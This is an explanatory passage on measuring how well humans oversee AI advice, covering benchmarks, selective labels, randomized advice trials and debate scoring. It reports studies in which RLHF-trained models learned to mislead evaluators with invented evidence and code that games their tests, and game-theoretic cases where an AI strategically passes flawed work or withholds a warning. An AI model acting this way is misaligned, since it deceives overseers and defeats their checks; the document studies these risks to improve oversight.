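Researchers who run a controlled experiment can state the payoffs, but critics object that this removes what the researchers wanted to study. Real reviewers care about their colleagues, their users and the quality of the code, and no bonus table captures all of that. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for the way explicit, simplified measures can narrow what people care about. A reviewer who works for points may stop noticing problems that earn none, such as a licence violation the researchers never thought to score.

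Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving payoffs out of an experiment does not make participants face the real ones. A traveller studies a flight's record carefully because a delay could make them miss an important event, but a participant has no event to miss. As with missing base rates, different participants then assume different payoffs, and nobody can grade the results.

They illustrate this with an imaginary study of election forecasts. Participants see a forecast, decide whether to vote, and win 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and doesn't affect the simulated result, so neither choice is better than the other. The researchers nonetheless conclude that an animated chart leads to better decisions, because participants who see it base their decision to vote most strongly on how close the race is.

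Adding payoffs alone would not fix the study. If voting cost 25 cents and participants knew that the simulation ignored their votes, they should never vote, and the share who did would measure only how many were confused. Researchers need a decision problem that is complete and relevant to their question.

Hullman and colleagues accept that some researchers want to observe how people apply their own values. Those researchers can describe what reviewers do, how long they take and what reasons they give, but cannot grade the reviewers' decisions. Hullman and colleagues also admit that applying laboratory results to the real world "will always be a leap of faith", even when the payoffs are clear.

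The critics' argument about grading is sound but slightly too strong, because Rambachan's misrankings can reveal some mistakes even when nobody has stated the payoffs. They are right that a high score in an experiment shows skill only at the problem the researchers set. If reviewers do well at a stated ratio of 20 and then approve almost everything at work, the experiment has at least shown that they can use the signals. The explanation must then be something that differs between the two settings, such as deadlines, incentives or what the reviewers believe about the code.

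## What if the truth is hidden or the AI adapts to its judge?

To compute a rational benchmark, an analyst needs past cases with known answers, and the signals must relate to the truth in the same way in future cases. Oversight often meets neither condition. Perhaps nobody knows whether a piece of AI work is sound, and an AI trained on its overseers' approval may learn to produce work that they misjudge.

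### Stand-ins for the truth

Researchers often test judges on questions that other people, with more knowledge or more time, have already answered. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an AI's answer about a long passage. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. Other participants had ten minutes to judge a program that the researchers could check with an average of 34 automatic tests.

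Tests like these show how people judge work that is beyond them, but only if someone else can do that work. They also miss any error that the experts miss. In the code example, eight of every 1,000 changes have a flaw that neither the assistant nor the reviewer notices. If the experts also missed those flaws, the best rule would appear to lose 0.252 per change instead of 0.412.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know where they put them. They suit rare failures, since an experimenter can plant as many as the study needs. But they measure only how often people catch planted errors, so the analyst still has to find the natural rate of flaws and the rate of false alarms some other way. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. If reviewers suspected 90% of planted flaws but only 60% of real ones, an analyst using the planted rate would estimate the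 loss from the best rule at 0.292.

Wen and colleagues found such a gap in an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the detector had scored 99.3% (guessing would score 50%) at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A similar detector did little better than guessing on a model that had picked up misleading habits in ordinary training.

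Another option is to wait and see what goes wrong. This captures real failures at their natural rate, but some flaws take years to surface, and a change that has caused no trouble may still be flawed. Researchers running a trial in Utah courts followed defendants for two years to see who was rearrested. A company that waited two years to evaluate a code assistant would probably have replaced it already.

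### When the decision hides the answer

Waiting also doesn't reveal whether the work that the overseer rejected was flawed. Suppose a team rejects every change that the assistant flags or the reviewer suspects. It accepts 656 of every 1,000 changes and eventually learns that eight of those were flawed. It never runs the other 344, so it never learns that 92 were flawed and 252 were sound. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

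The team knows that the eight missed flaws lost it 160. Its needless rejections lost it between 0 and 344, so it can only narrow its average loss to between 0.16 and 0.504 per change. If an analyst dropped the rejected changes, the flaw rate would appear to be 1.2% instead of 10%, and accepting everything would appear to be the best policy.

The biopsy example from Guo and colleagues has the same structure, since the doctor learns whether the disease is present only by doing the biopsy. The code team's problem is easier to solve, because it can pay an expert to examine a random sample of the rejected changes. It could also accept a few of them at random, but each acceptance would add about 4.6 to the expected loss.

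### Measuring the effect of advice anyway

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that an experiment can measure how much advice improves decisions even when it cannot measure how good the decisions are. The researchers randomly choose which cases come with advice. In the code example, suppose reviewers without flags reject a change only if they find it suspicious, and reviewers with flags reject a change if they find it suspicious or it is flagged.

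| Per 1,000 changes | Without flags | With flags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed and accepted (observed) | 40 | 8 | −32 |
| Sound and accepted (observed) | 720 | 648 | −72 |
| Sound and rejected (hidden) | 180 | 252 | +72 |

The analyst cannot see the last row, but can work out its final entry. Random assignment makes the total number of sound changes the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. If reviewers with flags accept 72 fewer sound changes, they must reject 72 more. Therefore

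change in loss = 20 × (change in flawed accepted) − 1 × (change in sound accepted)

which is 20 × (−32) + 72 = −568, or −0.568 per change. This is exactly the drop from 0.98 to 0.412, although the analyst knows neither of those figures.

The proof assumes that whether a case comes with advice is random, at least among cases with the same recorded features, and that every case has some chance of coming with advice and some chance of coming without it. It also assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the overseer's decision, a condition the researchers call single-blinding, and that one case's advice does not influence decisions on other cases.

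Code review could easily break these conditions. If a reviewer passes a flag on to the developer, who fixes the bug before the change goes live, the flag has affected the outcome other than through the reviewer's decision. Reviewers might also learn from the flags what to look for and use that knowledge on changes without flags. But the analyst doesn't need to know what the reviewers knew or why they decided as they did, which would be impossible to record in most workplaces.

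Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each person on a signature or require cash bail. For a random half of the cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. The researchers recorded whether people missed court, were arrested for a new crime or were arrested for a new violent crime.

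The judge agreed with the formula about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but decisions did not improve significantly on any of the three outcomes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the effect of a simple scoring formula is a poor guide to the effect of a modern AI's advice.

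Nobody in the trial simply followed the formula, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well doing so would have worked. The range is narrow when the judge and the formula mostly agree. It was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. For violent crime, they found the judge better than the formula if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the figure was 1.63. The data did not show the formula to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

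In the code example, the team would learn very little from the same calculation. Following the assistant alone would mean accepting 174 unflagged but suspicious changes, which both groups of reviewers reject. Depending on how many of these are flawed, doing so could reduce the loss by up to 0.174 per change or increase it by up to 3.48. (The true figure is an increase of 0.078.) The experiment would show that the assistant helps the reviewer, but it could not show whether the reviewer is still needed or produce a rational benchmark.

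The method also considers only what would happen if the judge released the person. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that a good decision depends on what would happen under each option. Cash bail prevents some defendants from committing a crime, makes no difference to others, and may lead some to offend who otherwise would not have. Similarly, rejecting a code change can do harm if the change would have fixed a security hole.

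Nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, so this richer analysis needs a stronger assumption, that the researchers have recorded everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. Imai and colleagues can defend it for the Utah trial, with 9,855 cases, because judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' accounts of the arrests. The assumption is harder to defend for code review, because few reviewers work from such a complete file.

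### Training on approval

Even a perfectly estimated benchmark can go out of date. The assistant's and reviewer's error rates describe how they perform on the kind of work the AI produces now. If developers train the AI to win the reviewer's approval, that work changes, and so does the information model.

Suppose the AI that writes the code learns to avoid whatever makes reviewers suspicious, without introducing fewer flaws. Reviewers would then suspect only 20% of flawed changes, the same percentage as for sound changes. A reviewer working alone would approve 80% of changes instead of 76%, and the developers might think the AI had improved. Rejecting on either signal would lose 0.572 per change. The new benchmark would be 0.49, which the team could reach by ignoring its reviewers' suspicions, but it would have to collect new cases with known answers to find this out.

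Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. To save time, developers usually replace the people during training with a "reward model" that imitates their ratings. Wen and colleagues trained small language models on the reading questions with two different reward models. On the programming problems, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to run only a few simple ones. Then 35 people judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing which outputs came from the trained models.

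| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators did not seem to put in less effort, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

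The error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. An ideal agent who knew about the shift could have reversed the evaluators' verdicts and been right 58.5% of the time. The verdicts were still informative, but a benchmark based on the untrained model would have led people to follow them instead of reversing them.

A later attempt to replicate the training casts doubt on how often this would happen in practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories. The trained model could therefore learn to give answers that sounded right, but could rarely learn to give correct ones.

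Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward still did not rise as accuracy fell. Some of the original result may have depended on the older model or its prompts.

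The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information available to evaluators, since real evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper never mentioned this choice. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

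So the original human results still show that approval can rise without a rise in correctness when the reward is a poor guide to the truth, but they don't show how often well-run training has this effect. A developer can find out by testing overseers on fresh questions with known answers and re-estimating the benchmark after each round of training.

### Who chooses the adviser's side?

Experimenters can instruct a model to mislead rather than wait for one to become misleading. Whether the adviser's arguments seem to help can depend on whether its side is assigned at random, as in ordinary consultancy, or chosen by the adviser, as in open consultancy.

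Suppose an adviser produces a convincing argument for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The table shows how an ideal judge with no other information should treat those arguments.

| | Side assigned at random | Adviser chooses, and is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance a convincing argument is right | 60% | 93% |
| Chance an unconvincing one is right | 20% | 69% |
| Best policy | Accept only convincing arguments | Accept every answer |
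| Accuracy | 65% | 90% |

When chance assigns the side, reading the arguments raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. When the adviser chooses, reading them adds nothing, because even an unconvincing argument probably supports the right answer. The adviser argues equally well in both cases, so an experimenter could report that the arguments are useful or useless depending on how the side was chosen.

Random assignment produces as many wrong answers as right ones, so a study can measure performance on both equally well. But Recchia and colleagues point out that in real use, judges know which answer the AI gave and may be biased towards it, a danger that random assignment hides. If the adviser chooses its own answer, judges have that knowledge, but the results then depend on how honest current models are. Recchia and colleagues also report Fabien Roger's argument that an adviser that chooses its own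 side is a tough comparison only if developers have trained it to persuade, and the adviser in their study had no such training.

### Scoring the adviser instead of the judge

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much an oversight method rewards an adviser for telling the truth. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

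Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the adviser argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the adviser argues for that instead. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A positive score means the adviser is more convincing when it argues for the true answer.

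The agent score difference can rank judges differently from the judge's payoff. When the adviser chooses a side and is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is 90% accurate. A sceptical judge, who accepts only convincing arguments, accepts 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones, and is therefore 85% accurate. The trusting judge has the higher payoff but rewards a lie as much as the truth, so that judge's agent score difference is zero. If we treat the sceptical judge's acceptance rates as the judge's probabilities, the difference is log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41.

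| How often the adviser argues for the truth | Accuracy of blind trust | Accuracy of the sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 0% | 0% | 40% |

Blind trust is the better policy as long as the adviser is truthful more than 80% of the time. Training the adviser on the judge's approval could make blind trust the worse policy, because nothing would keep the adviser truthful if the judge approved whatever it said. The judge's payoff is therefore the right measure for an organisation using a fixed adviser, but the agent score difference matters more when the judge's decisions will train the next adviser.

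Sudhir and colleagues also combine the two by assuming that an adviser is more likely to choose the truth when it pays better:

P(adviser argues for the truth) = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

A smaller β means that the adviser responds more strongly to the reward. With β = 1, when the judge trusts the adviser blindly, the adviser is truthful half the time and the judge is 50% accurate. When the judge is sceptical, the adviser is truthful 60% of the time and the judge is 70% accurate, which reverses the original ranking.

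They tried the measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with a small OpenAI model as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the advisers. They used a quadratic score instead of a logarithmic one to avoid infinite values.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, adviser rewarded for agreeing | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
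| One adviser whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate rewarded truth-telling the most, but only slightly more than letting the judge answer alone. Letting the judge question a single adviser did far worse than having the judge read one argument from it, perhaps because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead.

These results come from a small demonstration with no human judges. The researchers told the advisers which answer to defend and had a language model write the wrong answers, so the lies may not resemble those of a model that had learned to deceive. The average can also hide a dangerous exception. If lying benefits an adviser on one question in a hundred, an adviser that can recognise that question may lie on it and be truthful on the rest. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst scores.

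### Can a strategic adviser have a benchmark?

The rational benchmark treats signals as fixed, like a weather forecast, but a strategic adviser chooses what to say based on how the judge will respond. If the analyst knows the adviser's reporting rule, the benchmark is still well defined, but the score it sets may be surprisingly low.

Economists call this situation Bayesian persuasion. Suppose an AI knows which of its code changes are flawed, has been trained to get as many accepted as possible, and reports each change as "sound" or "flawed". The reviewer knows the reporting rule but has no other signal, and accepts a change if the chance of a flaw is no more than 1/21. The AI's best rule is to call all 900 sound changes sound, along with 45 of the 100 flawed ones. Exactly 1/21 of the 945 changes it recommends are then flawed, so the reviewer accepts them all. The 45 accepted flawed changes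 lose 20 each, for a total of 900, or 0.90 per change. Rejecting everything unread would lose the same amount, so the report doesn't help the reviewer, even though the AI has complete information and the reviewer reasons perfectly.

A reviewer who could commit in advance to rejecting everything unless at most 1% of the recommended changes were flawed would do better. The AI would then do best to pass only nine flawed changes, and the loss would fall to 0.18. The threat to reject even changes that are individually worth accepting makes the AI more honest. Because the reviewer's policy helps determine the signals, an ideal agent who takes the best action in each case no longer sets an upper limit on performance.

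The AI might also be unable to commit to a reporting rule. It would then gain by calling every change sound, the reviewer would learn to ignore it, and the loss would again be 0.90. Signalling games, where one party's action may reveal what it knows, often have several stable outcomes, each with its own information model. In those cases, the payoffs and the facts alone don't determine a single benchmark.

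Signals can fail even when the AI and the overseer have the same goal. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The operator puts the chance of collapse at 30%, so the expected value is +49 and the operator lets the robot proceed. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is failing. Asking for oversight lowers the payoff by 100, and an operator who doesn't treat the request as a warning will still let the robot proceed, so the robot doesn't ask and the shelf collapses.

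If the operator and the robot both understood that a request means danger, the operator would stop the grab. Tong calculates that this would be worth 96 more on average than never asking, after accounting for the penalty for requests and the robot's uncertainty about the operator's preferences. A benchmark for the pair should assume this shared understanding, but one for the operator alone should not, because the operator cannot create it without the robot. Tong also shows how the operator could learn over repeated rounds from past accidents or the robot's earlier requests.

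Tong's exact results cover a single decision in which the robot and the operator share the same payoffs. Tong only partially analyses repeated decisions and leaves open what happens when one action changes the situation for the next, as when a coding agent builds on its own earlier work. Sudhir and colleagues found that more capable debaters had more to gain from the truth, but warn that this trend is not guaranteed to hold for systems more capable than people. Neither work proves that training on an overseer's judgements will produce a truthful adviser when the adviser's aims conflict with the overseer's.
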